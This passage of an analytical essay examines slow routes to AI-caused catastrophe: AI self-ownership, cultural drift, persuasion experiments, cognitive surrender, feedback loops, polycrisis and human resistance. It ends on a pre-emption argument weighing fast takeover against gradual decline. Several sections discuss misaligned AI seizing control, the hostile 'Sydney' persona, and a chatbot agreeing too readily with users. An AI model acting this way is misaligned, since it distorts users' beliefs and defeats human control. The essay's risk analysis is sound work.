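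Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, perhaps through companies or trusts with no human beneficiary. Such ownership would probably spread slowly. Suppose AI systems held 1% of all capital and reinvested everything, so that their holdings grew by 10% a year, while human owners spent some of their returns and their holdings grew by 7%. AI systems would need more than 160 years to own half. They could reach half much sooner only if their returns were far higher, or if people gave them property or lost it to them through fraud.

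Taxation could solve much of the problem, and growth would make it affordable. If the economy grew tenfold, a transfer of 6% of national income would replace everything that workers earn today. But companies can move profits and computing to another country, and the owners who would pay the tax could use their wealth to oppose it. Strikes have historically given workers a strong way to counter such opposition. Workers would need to secure the tax while a strike could still stop production. In Korinek and Suh's example, that is during the years when wages are rising and few people see any need for the tax.

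## Cultural routes and the pace of changing beliefs

Workers would fight for such a tax in time only if enough of them believed they needed and deserved it. These beliefs are part of culture, which Kulveit and colleagues define broadly to include practices, values, art and media. In a cultural route to catastrophe, AI changes what people believe and want until they harm themselves or stop objecting when others harm them.

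### Why harmful ideas have had limits

People learn most of what they believe and do from other people. They copy some ideas more than others, so the common ones tend to be useful, appealing or hard to avoid. Researchers call this process cultural evolution. It doesn't reliably favour ideas that are good for people. Chain letters, for example, spread because they threaten readers with bad luck.

Until now, though, even a harmful idea has needed living people to hold it and pass it on. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because of a prophecy that the dead would return and drive out the British. About 40,000 people starved, and presumably few survivors wanted to try again. The Shakers, an American religious group, required celibacy and could grow only by converting adults or taking in children. They had several thousand members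 in the mid-19th century but have almost died out.

*Transmission coupling mechanisms* (Boyd and Richerson, 2010) reviews a version of this process that works on whole groups. Groups with customs that help them compete tend to grow or replace others, and their customs spread with them. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that a custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. If AI changes culture within decades, people can't count on competition between groups to remove the harmful changes in time and would have to notice the harm themselves.

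### Ideas that no longer need people

Cultural evolution requires new ideas, ways of passing them on, and a process that makes some ideas more common than others. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises an argument by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues that machines are changing all three at once. AI systems produce new stories and game strategies, chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommendation software determines which posts people see.

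The printing press also changed how ideas spread, but a person still had to write the book and another to read it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could replace people in every part of this process. One AI system could write an article, another recommend it and a third summarise it, and a company could then train its next model on the result. An ideology that led its followers to starve could outlive them if machines kept repeating it.

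Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave similarly. But people were still doing most of the selecting. They spread these conversations because they found them fascinating, and AI companies now usually modify their products to prevent such behaviour. The old limit on harmful ideas would disappear only if people stopped choosing what goes into new models, or no longer understood what they were choosing.

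### Persuasion within minutes

A conversation can change someone's mind in minutes, a social norm usually takes years to shift, and a population's values can take decades to change as younger people replace older ones. Most of the experimental evidence on how AI affects beliefs comes from conversations.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with highly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group discussed a non-political topic with AI.

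| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after extra coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped to choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching them on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap, but their improvement wasn't statistically significant.

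AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and whether the claims were true mattered much less. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

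Most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the control group gave, and professional fundraisers persuaded them to give 7 pence more. Four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. Some beliefs may stay changed for longer. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, with no sign of fading after two months.

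AI can hold far more conversations than human canvassers can, though each one isn't much shorter. Ten million conversations of 14 minutes would occupy about 1,400 full-time canvassers for a year, whereas AI could hold them in a day if enough people agreed to talk. These participants were paid volunteers, and most voters wouldn't spend a quarter of an hour debating policy with a stranger, so getting enough people to agree would be hard. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow.

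### Wording, opinions and judgement

AI can also influence people who only wanted help with something else. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey straight afterwards, but the researchers didn't test whether the change lasted.

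Changes in wording have been quick and widespread. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often in the 18 months after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. Picking up a word is also much easier than changing a moral belief, so this is better evidence that AI influences many people than that it influences them deeply.

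Handing over judgement to AI matters more. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Many could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers controlled whether its advice was correct. Good advice improved their accuracy, but bad advice left them less accurate than people without AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its summary of the experiments that consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave also found that incentives for accuracy didn't remove the harm from bad advice, and that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it.

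They call this "cognitive surrender", which means accepting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Using a calculator is different because people still work out what to calculate. The experiments measured immediate answers, so they can't show whether people lose the ability to reason. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) comes closer to showing lasting harm. It found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they retained.

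In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to see how often people hand over judgement in ordinary use. About 0.08% had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, often because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought. At that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer.

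About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and apparently sent the answers word for word. A few later regretted messages that AI had drafted. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated, though this may partly reflect a change in who gives ratings. They could examine only single conversations, so they couldn't tell how long any effect lasted.

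AI companions might have a stronger influence because people return to them every day. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI can offer patience and affection on demand, which few people can get from others. In a four-week experiment with 981 people in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues found that participants who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

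### Norms and generations

Norms can shift quickly once people see that others have changed their minds. Gallup found that the share of Americans who supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, which is fast for a moral question but still took 25 years.

AI could speed up this kind of change by altering what people think everyone else believes. In experiments published in 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name for a face in a photograph. When about a quarter of a group consistently pushed a different name, the rest usually switched to it. AI-run accounts could cheaply supply such a minority, or the appearance of one. However, the result may not apply to beliefs such as religion, because people who change religion can lose their families, while the participants risked nothing by renaming a stranger's face.

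Companies could also change norms unintentionally. Hundreds of millions of people consult a few AI systems, and one update can change the advice they all receive overnight. If these systems began to treat a disputed practice as normal, people might come to accept it within a few years, even if nobody campaigned for it.

AI can do less to speed up the replacement of one generation by the next. Suppose people form their basic values by the age of 18 and live to 78. Even if AI tutors and companions gave every teenager new values starting today, it would take 30 years for people with those values to make up half of the adult population. It would take less time only if adults changed their values too. AI therefore seems most likely to shorten the time norms take to change, perhaps from decades to years. It could make persuasion far more common without making each conversation much faster.

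### What would make cultural change catastrophic

A change in values would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody were left who was both willing and able to reverse the damage. The fact that earlier generations would have hated a change isn't enough to make it a catastrophe. Many people in 1700, for example, would have been appalled by religious tolerance.

Cultures have recovered from long, determined attempts to change them. The Soviet government suppressed religion for about seventy years, yet the share of Russians who called themselves Orthodox Christians rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008, according to the Pew Research Center. Believers had kept the tradition alive in private, and other countries had preserved it openly. To rule out a similar recovery, AI would have to change nearly every community or give the people with the new values lasting power over the rest.

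Cultural change could in principle cause extinction by itself if people stopped having children, perhaps because they preferred AI companions to human partners, but it would take a very long time. South Korea had about 0.75 births per woman in 2024, compared with the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. If that rate applied everywhere and each generation took 30 years, the population would take about 260 years to fall from eight billion to one million. Communities that still wanted large families would also make up a growing share of the population, and would probably reverse the decline long before then.

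A faster route to mass death needs someone or something to act on the new values. In August 2025, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, described one to Wiblin. He imagined a family living comfortably on an acre of land, long after machines had taken over the economy. The government, or the rest of the economy, starts to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support perhaps millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving. People lose the resources they need to live because the culture no longer considers their claim legitimate.

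In this story, land or energy has to be scarce, and someone who holds the new values has to be able to take it from people. Cultural change removes the reasons not to kill people, but the deaths themselves come about through the economy and the state. Duvenaud admits he has no conclusive argument that people would fail to keep a small share of the wealth indefinitely. People could also lose control of culture without anyone dying. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possibility to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the society around them.

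### Whether people would choose a better culture

Tom Davidson doubts that culture would turn against people as long as they have most of the money. AI might produce nearly all films, news and advice, but people would decide what to buy. He accepts that AI could exploit some people's weaknesses, but he argues that those people would visibly do badly and lose status. People who chose healthier culture would do well, and others would copy them. An ideology that called for human extinction would also have to overcome people's strong instinct to stay alive.

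Smoking supports this argument but shows how slow the correction can be. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 11% do today, with the lowest rates among the well educated. But lung cancer usually appears decades after someone starts smoking, so for a long time many of the people who seemed worth copying were smokers. If AI changes a culture within five years and the harm takes twenty years to show, people will copy the wrong examples for fifteen years.

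Copying successful people can also spread habits that harm the group. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, modelled a population in which everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their model, and the group progresses because others then learn from them. If the best person has skill z, and N people all learn in the same way, their assumptions imply that the best result in the next round will on average be about

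z − α + β × (ln N + 0.58)

Here α is the typical learning error and β measures how much results vary. With 1,000 people, α = 4 and β = 1, the best skill rises by about 3.5 per round. In the main example, people who let AI do most of the work halve both the error and the variation, and the best skill in their group rises by only 1.7. People who use AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves reduce the error by 20% and the variation by 5%, and the best skill in their group rises by 3.9.

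The problem arises when both kinds of people live in the same group. With these numbers, those who let AI do the work end up on average 1.7 below the person they copied, while those who only take suggestions end up 2.7 below. People who let AI do the work therefore look more successful, and others adopt their habit even though it slows everyone's progress. Zhong and colleagues found that competition between groups could favour the better habit, but only if people learned mainly from members of their own group. That seems unlikely when people everywhere use the same few AI systems. The model shows that Davidson's mechanism can fail when a habit benefits each person who adopts it but harms the group as a whole. Because it measures skill and assumes the size of AI's effects, it doesn't show that people would copy habits that make them miserable.

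Consumers may not want what is good for them either. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trained its models to earn immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse. Davidson could reply that people judge a product differently after a year of use, which a thumbs-up doesn't measure.

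Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, raises the deeper problem that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. Someone whose values have changed may feel only that she now wants different things, whereas she would know if she had lost her job. If people come to admire those who depend most on AI, they will spread that dependence by copying whoever seems to be flourishing. Kulveit and colleagues also accept that culture shapes preferences, but they think we can still compare how different cultures affect people's welfare.

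Sahoo goes too far in suggesting that people can't recognise this kind of change at all. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 48% of American teenagers said social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, up from 32% in 2022. They had grown up with social media and still saw harm in it. But only 14% thought it had a mostly negative effect on them personally, and most teenagers kept using it.

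## How the routes speed up or slow down one another

Worries about social media can lead to new laws. In December 2025, Australia began requiring the main platforms to bar children under 16 from having accounts. But the companies that own those platforms can lobby against such laws and spend some of their profits persuading the public that the laws are unnecessary.

A route that would take decades on its own may take only years if changes elsewhere remove what was holding it back. It may also slow down or stop if people resist it or if trouble in one part of society disrupts another.

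### How power in one domain carries over to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which healthy parts of society might correct unhealthy ones can also do damage, because nothing about them favours human interests. Governments regulate markets and voters replace governments, but companies can also use money to influence laws and opinions, governments can change who earns money, and public opinion affects what governments and companies dare to do.

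Suppose the law requires a qualified accountant to sign every company's audit. Nobody involved wants to disempower humanity, but accountancy firms would save a lot if software could sign instead, so they lobby to change the law and pay for advertising that makes human auditors look slow and old-fashioned. Once the law changes, the firms employ fewer accountants, so they have more money for the next campaign and fewer accountants are left to oppose it.

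The strength of such a loop depends on how much more change each round of change causes. If automating 100 jobs pays for lobbying that leads to the automation of another 50, which leads to another 25, and so on, the total is 200. If each round is 90% as large as the one before, the total is 1,000. If each round is at least as large as the one before, automation continues until no jobs are left to automate. Nobody has measured the ratio between rounds for AI, so even where a loop exists, we don't know how much it would speed up change.

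Kulveit and colleagues give the tobacco industry as a historical example. For decades, it used its profits to influence governments and public attitudes, though it couldn't prevent the eventual decline in smoking.

Attempts to slow one route can speed up another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. If a government protects people from manipulative AI by controlling what they can read, a later government could use the same powers against its critics. Such remedies can still be useful, but the details matter. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in most years since 2016 it has paid less than the original formula would have given.

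### Harms that converge

Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 combines harms that a society might survive one at a time. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI-generated fakes are so common that people can't tell whether a message from a friend is real. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power and communication networks. Governments, including democratic ones, watch almost everyone, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would have paid for a proper basic income. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

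An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power across three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, and people riot. Years of fake news have left them unwilling to trust official instructions, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under conditions they weren't built for. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

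If the power failed in a society with sound finances and trusted officials, engineers would probably restore it while most people waited. The slow part of Kasirzadeh's route removes the money, trust and cooperation that recovery requires, and people may not notice the loss until they need them. Similarly, a bank can look healthy for years after its loans have gone bad, then fail within days when depositors ask for their money.

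Kasirzadeh's choice of trigger weakens her example, though. She argues that a modest shock could destroy a fragile enough society, but a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster for any society. The scenario would support her hypothesis better if it began with an ordinary blackout.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more general terms why several harms might be worse than their sum. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the start, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system has an unlimited appetite for power. Even so, he describes four ways in which AI could weaken a society's ability to deal with problems:

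- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, partly because people who are shut out of the elite may try to overthrow it.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the harm with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act would have the least reason to.
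- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong.

Any of these routes could make an unrelated danger worse. For instance, a government dealing with riots and cyberattacks has less time to inspect laboratories for biological weapons.

Some routes would slow others down. Bales says that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which could prevent other harms. A war that damaged Taiwan's chip factories would slow automation almost everywhere. Bales leaves helpful interactions aside because he wants to know how things could go very badly, so he shows that a polycrisis is possible but not that it is likely.

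### How a slow route can end suddenly

A polycrisis could also make a sudden AI takeover easier. If people have already put AI in charge of most companies, weapons and government offices, misaligned systems would need much less ability to seize the rest. Bales adds that concentrated power is easier to capture, because an attacker needs to defeat only a few people or organisations. Historians sometimes use this to explain why Spain conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America, where power was more dispersed. A takeover that looks implausible today might therefore become plausible after years of gradual change, even if AI systems had become no more ambitious.

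Weak governments could also give way to very strong ones. Bales suggests that AI might first reduce a state's capacity to govern, which would make a coup easier, and that the new rulers could then use AI to control the population. The decline might take ten years, while the coup itself might take a day.

People's resistance can be just as sudden. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. The first will riot whatever the others do, the second will join once one person is rioting, the third once two are, and so on. The whole crowd riots. But if the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, only the first person riots. An observer could hardly have told the two crowds apart beforehand, so years of quiet are weak evidence that people will accept what is happening to them.

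### Several emergencies at once

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the most likely kind of AI catastrophe would have no single cause. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, a post from early 2025, he imagines superintelligence arriving six months to three years after AI that transforms the economy. In between, AI systems behave well enough to be extremely useful, but nobody knows how to make their superintelligent successors safe. At least three companies are within six months of one another, and none dares to stop.

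Five dangers then become serious at about the same time. Rival countries might go to war, someone might use AI to create a pandemic, a company might become too powerful for any government to control, one country might gain the means to dominate all others, or AI systems might take over. Leaders have to act quickly on poor information, and each can give a reasonable excuse for continuing, usually that a competitor or another government would not have stopped.

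The overlap makes each danger harder to deal with. Suppose each of the five takes senior officials six months of full attention, and they can handle only one at a time. If the dangers are spread over ten years, they take up a quarter of the officials' time. If all five arrive together and become irreversible after 18 months, the officials can deal with only three. The other two become irreversible, even though the officials had three times as long as they needed to deal with either one alone.

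A government could reduce this problem by assigning a different team to each danger, and AI could help the teams work faster. But the same few people still have to make some of the decisions. A president can't fully delegate a choice between slowing down a company and keeping ahead of a rival country.

Hobbhahn's argument depends heavily on his timetable, which has AI replacing a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. He expected AI to do eight-hour machine-learning engineering tasks reliably in 2026. OpenAI's agents still failed at most four- to eight-hour research tasks in October, so his timetable may be somewhat too early, although the tasks aren't identical. He also assumes that most people dislike AI but no social movement becomes strong enough to change its course. This assumption matters because a strong movement could lengthen the period or prevent it from starting.

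### The missing resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that descriptions of gradual catastrophe generally underestimate resistance. His main examples are Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues. In both, one harm strengthens another, but people who lose their jobs, privacy and influence hardly organise or fight. He considers this unrealistic because earlier technological upheavals repeatedly provoked resistance.

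The criticism is mostly fair, although neither account leaves out resistance entirely. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, but their governments respond with more of it. Her diagram of accumulating harm also has a jagged line, to allow for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that governments have always had reason to fear revolution, but they expect AI to help security forces predict unrest and stop it early. People resist in both accounts but lose, and neither explains in any detail why they would lose everywhere.

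Jedlička's second objection is that countries differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States and may absorb job losses with less unrest. China's government controls both its companies and public debate more tightly. AI could therefore spread faster in some countries than in others, and its effects could differ too. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect a global and permanent loss of influence. That would require every major country to fail to prevent it, or those that failed to overpower the rest.

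Kulveit and colleagues fear that states that limit AI to protect their citizens will fall behind competitors that don't. A reader of Hobbhahn's post illustrated this with a story about a country that bans automation to bring back jobs. The jobs don't return, because automated economies abroad outbid the country for raw materials and take over its export markets, while its research companies leave. But the story is invented, and a bloc as large as the European Union would have more options, such as refusing to buy goods from countries without similar rules.

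Jedlička expects people to take different sides. Many would depend on AI companies for income, and others might become attached to AI systems. He cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and sought comfort from them when separated from their mothers. Other people react against anything that seems to limit their freedom. He imagines "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" forming rival political blocs, so a struggle over AI could turn into a conflict between groups of people.

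### A rupture before the technology arrives

Jedlička thinks society could change before AI becomes extremely capable, rather than afterwards as in most accounts. He defines a "social singularity" as a sudden break in how society works, caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, the point at which AI far surpasses people or begins to improve itself explosively. People who believe superintelligence is near could change the course of events even if they are wrong, just as customers who believe their bank is about to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

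Governments that expect superintelligence might ban further AI development, which could keep the prediction from coming true. They might also race to build it first, or attack a rival that seems about to succeed. Jedlička counts hunger strikes outside AI companies, attempts to corrupt training data, and strikes over the use of AI as early signs of resistance. Calls in 2026 to slow AI development may be another.

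Jedlička's idea of a social singularity usefully separates the date when AI becomes dangerous from the date when people start to act as though it were. He says a social singularity has occurred once people's response is strong enough to redirect how AI develops. This is hard to test, because he gives no way to recognise that point in advance and almost any major change in AI policy could qualify afterwards. He also admits that the timing is very hard to predict, so the idea is more a reason to doubt forecasts of smooth decline than a forecast itself.

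### What earlier resistance achieved

The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812. They organised quickly, but Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, and textile production continued to mechanise. This supports Jedlička's claim that people will resist, but not the hope that they will succeed.

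He says less about the Swing Riots, which help his case more. From 1830, English farm workers destroyed threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who wrote the standard history of the riots, concluded that farmers used fewer of the machines for years afterward. In 2020, the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that threshing machines caused less rioting where workers had other job options. If that holds for AI, unrest would be most likely where AI replaces many people at once, and a slower rollout might provoke less unrest.

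Modern workers have advantages that those labourers lacked. They can vote, and Jedlička points out that many people threatened by AI are skilled professionals who know how to organise. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule that studios can't force them to use AI. But that strike worked because the studios still needed writers.

His example of the printing press is much less encouraging. The press helped spread Reformation ideas and, in his view, plausibly contributed to the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618 and killed several million people. The war started more than 160 years after Gutenberg's first books, so it is weak evidence of how quickly AI might cause a rupture. But it shows that a conflict over changes that a technology helped bring about can itself be a catastrophe.

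Resistance to AI could therefore slow one route to catastrophe but open a faster one. A government that fears an uprising has a reason to automate its police sooner. Jedlička accepts that rulers who suppress a revolt may come out stronger, which could delay change for decades or fix a society's path permanently. Peaceful resistance that began early, while governments still depended on human police and taxpayers, would carry less of this risk.

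### When resistance is strong enough

An invented example shows what decides between decline and recovery. Suppose people have already lost 10% of their influence, and the lost amount grows by 25% a year when nobody resists. They would then lose everything in a little over ten years. Now suppose that resistance wins back a share r of the loss each year, after it has grown:

next year's loss = this year's loss × 1.25 × (1 − r)

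At r = 20%, growth and resistance cancel out exactly, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If resistance wins back 15% each year, the loss reaches 34% after twenty years and 100% after about 38. Resistance at that rate makes the route almost four times as long but doesn't prevent total loss. If resistance wins back 25%, the loss falls to 3% after twenty years. In general, if the loss grows by a share g each year, resistance reduces it over time only if r is greater than g/(1 + g).

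A fixed r is unrealistic, though, because people who lose influence also lose some of their ability to resist. Suppose r is 30% when people have lost no influence and falls in proportion to their losses, so that it is 15% when they have lost half. Growth and resistance then balance when people have lost a third of their influence. The following table starts just below that point and compares outcomes with and without a sudden shock, such as a war or a blackout, that takes away another ten percentage points of their influence.

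| Year | Influence lost without the shock | Influence lost with the shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 28% | 47% |
| 10 | 24% | 68% |
| 13 | 22% | 100% |

The society without the shock slowly recovers, while the other loses everything. The decline looks slow at first, with people losing seven percentage points in the first five years after the shock, but they lose 32 in the last three.

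Losses could also strengthen resistance, as Jedlička expects, by making people angrier and better organised. Suppose resistance wins back only 10% at first, but this rises by three percentage points for every ten points of influence that people lose. Growth and resistance again balance when people have lost a third of their influence, but this time the loss settles there. If a shock pushes it higher, it gradually falls back to a third.

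Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues largely about which of these patterns is closer to the truth. I suspect that both are right at different stages. People can get angry as soon as they notice the harm, and they keep much of their power to act on that anger until employers no longer need their work and governments no longer need their obedience. But if prosperity hides the harm until they have lost that power, the anger could come too late.

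Faster AI progress makes this more likely, because people have to resist more and have less time to organise. If the loss grew by 50% a year instead of 25%, people would have to win back a third of it each year, instead of a fifth, to hold it steady.

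## Whether slow routes can be the main concern

Even if a society resists too weakly to stop a slow decline, a faster catastrophe could destroy it before the decline is complete. For this reason, some people who worry about AI takeover see gradual disempowerment as a secondary problem, while others see it as the greater danger. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "main concern" means.

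Slow routes could be the main concern for any of three reasons. They could be the most likely way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. They could be the largest danger left if humanity avoids the fast catastrophes, even if humanity probably won't avoid them. Or an extra year of work could remove more risk from slow routes than from any others.

These meanings can give different answers. Suppose fast routes have a 60% chance of ending in existential catastrophe and, if humanity survives them, slow routes have a 75% chance. The overall chance of catastrophe by a slow route is then 30%, half the chance by a fast one. Yet anyone planning for a world that has survived the fast routes should focus mostly on the slow ones.

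### The pre-emption argument

The argument for treating slow routes as secondary starts from what AI would have to be able to do. AI that could replace nearly all workers and officials could probably also help someone seize a state or build new weapons, and if misaligned it might take over. Any of these could happen within days or months, whereas pushing people out of the economy and government takes years. A fast catastrophe would therefore tend to come first, and it would leave nothing for the slow route to ruin. If so, the probability of a slow catastrophe is

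P(slow) = S × q

Here S is the chance that no fast existential catastrophe happens before the slow route's point of no return, and q is the chance of the slow catastrophe in that case. The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that q is 50%, that the slow route reaches its point of no return after ten years, and that the hazard rate of a fast catastrophe stays constant until then.

| Fast hazard rate per year | Fast catastrophe within ten years | Slow catastrophe |
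| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 4% | 34% | 33% |
| 5% | 40% | 30% |
| 10% | 65% | 17% |

The two risks are equal at a hazard rate of about 4% a year. In general, the slow risk is larger only if S, the probability of avoiding a fast catastrophe, is greater than 1/(1 + q), where q is the probability of a slow catastrophe in a world that has avoided a fast one. If the fast risk exceeded 50%, a slow catastrophe would be less likely than a fast one even if it were certain in every surviving world.

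*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for example, implies that S is small, because it treats loss of control, probably followed by extinction, as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon. If humanity had a 20% chance of avoiding that outcome, slow routes could add at most 20 percentage points of risk, however dangerous they were.

A fast catastrophe needn't come early, which weakens the case for dismissing slow routes. A takeover could happen in one day and still be twenty years away if AI systems need robots to survive without people. Office automation needs no robots, so companies and governments could hand over a great deal to AI before a takeover is possible.

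The slow route also only has to become irreversible before a fast catastrophe happens, even if it finishes later. If the point of no return in the example came after two years instead of ten, then even with a 10% annual risk of a fast catastrophe, the chance of one before that point would be 19%, compared with 41% for the slow route. A takeover in year five could still kill everyone, but by then they would already have lost their chance to recover from the slow route.

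Most fast disasters would also leave survivors. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people might delay automation by decades without preventing it. Only existential catastrophes belong in the calculation of S, and many of the wars and coups that AI might cause would not be existential.

The worlds that survive the fast dangers may be unusual, so q can differ from the average danger of the slow route. Suppose half of all possible worlds have competent institutions, with a 10% risk of a fast catastrophe and a 20% risk of a slow one if they survive. The other half have poor institutions, with risks of 60% and 80%. The average of the two slow risks is 50%, but competent worlds make up 69% of the survivors, so q is only 38%. q could instead be higher than the average if humanity survived because AI turned out to be easy to control, since people might then trust it with more.

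### Critch's forecast

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch forecast a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave another 50% chance that people would gradually surrender the Earth to automated industry and die out that way, which leaves a 15% chance of survival. In the formula, S is 65% and q is 50/65, or about 77%. Slow extinction is therefore the larger risk in his forecast, both in total probability and among the worlds that survive the early danger.

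Even the slow process is fairly fast. Critch put 80% of its probability in the 2030s and expected the last people to die in the 2040s. He gave the process a 50% probability overall, so the share in the 2030s is 40%. His post has that figure, but he wrote 44% in a reply to a reader's comment.

Critch imagines that industries such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight come to serve only machines, while industries that serve people, such as healthcare and farming, decline. People then die from pollution, a shortage of resources or war. He expects 1% to 10% of people to accept this and to gain power from it until they die too. Some might care only about their own goals, and others might welcome machines as humanity's successors. He bases this estimate largely on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, so it is weak evidence about what governments or the public would tolerate.

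One reader replied that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power. On this view, the hard part would be recognising the danger and agreeing on a remedy, and AI could help with both. If that lowered q from 77% to 20%, the slow risk would fall to 13%, well below Critch's 35% for early loss of control. The slow risk exceeds that 35% only if q is above 54%.

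Another reader made a version of the pre-emption argument: any technology that could run a whole economy without people would probably also make it easy to kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose, so extinction through industry seemed redundant. Critch replied that he had already included such cases in the 35%. He agreed that if everyone were dead by 2035, a sudden loss of control would be the most likely cause, but his forecast also covers extinctions that become inevitable in the 2030s and are complete by 2050.

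That reply deals with double counting but not with the reader's main point. Critch's figures imply a hazard rate for fast catastrophes of about 6% a year until 2030, and then only seven more percentage points of risk from loss of control after that. If the hazard rate stayed at 6% through the 2030s, the cumulative probability of a fast catastrophe would reach 61% by 2040. The probability of a slow one would then be at most 39%, or about 30% if q were still 77%. Critch's ranking therefore depends on humanity learning to control AGI soon after building it. He assumes that AI systems will be obedient by the time the slow process becomes serious, but the technology for a deliberate attack would still exist.

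### Slow causes of a fast catastrophe

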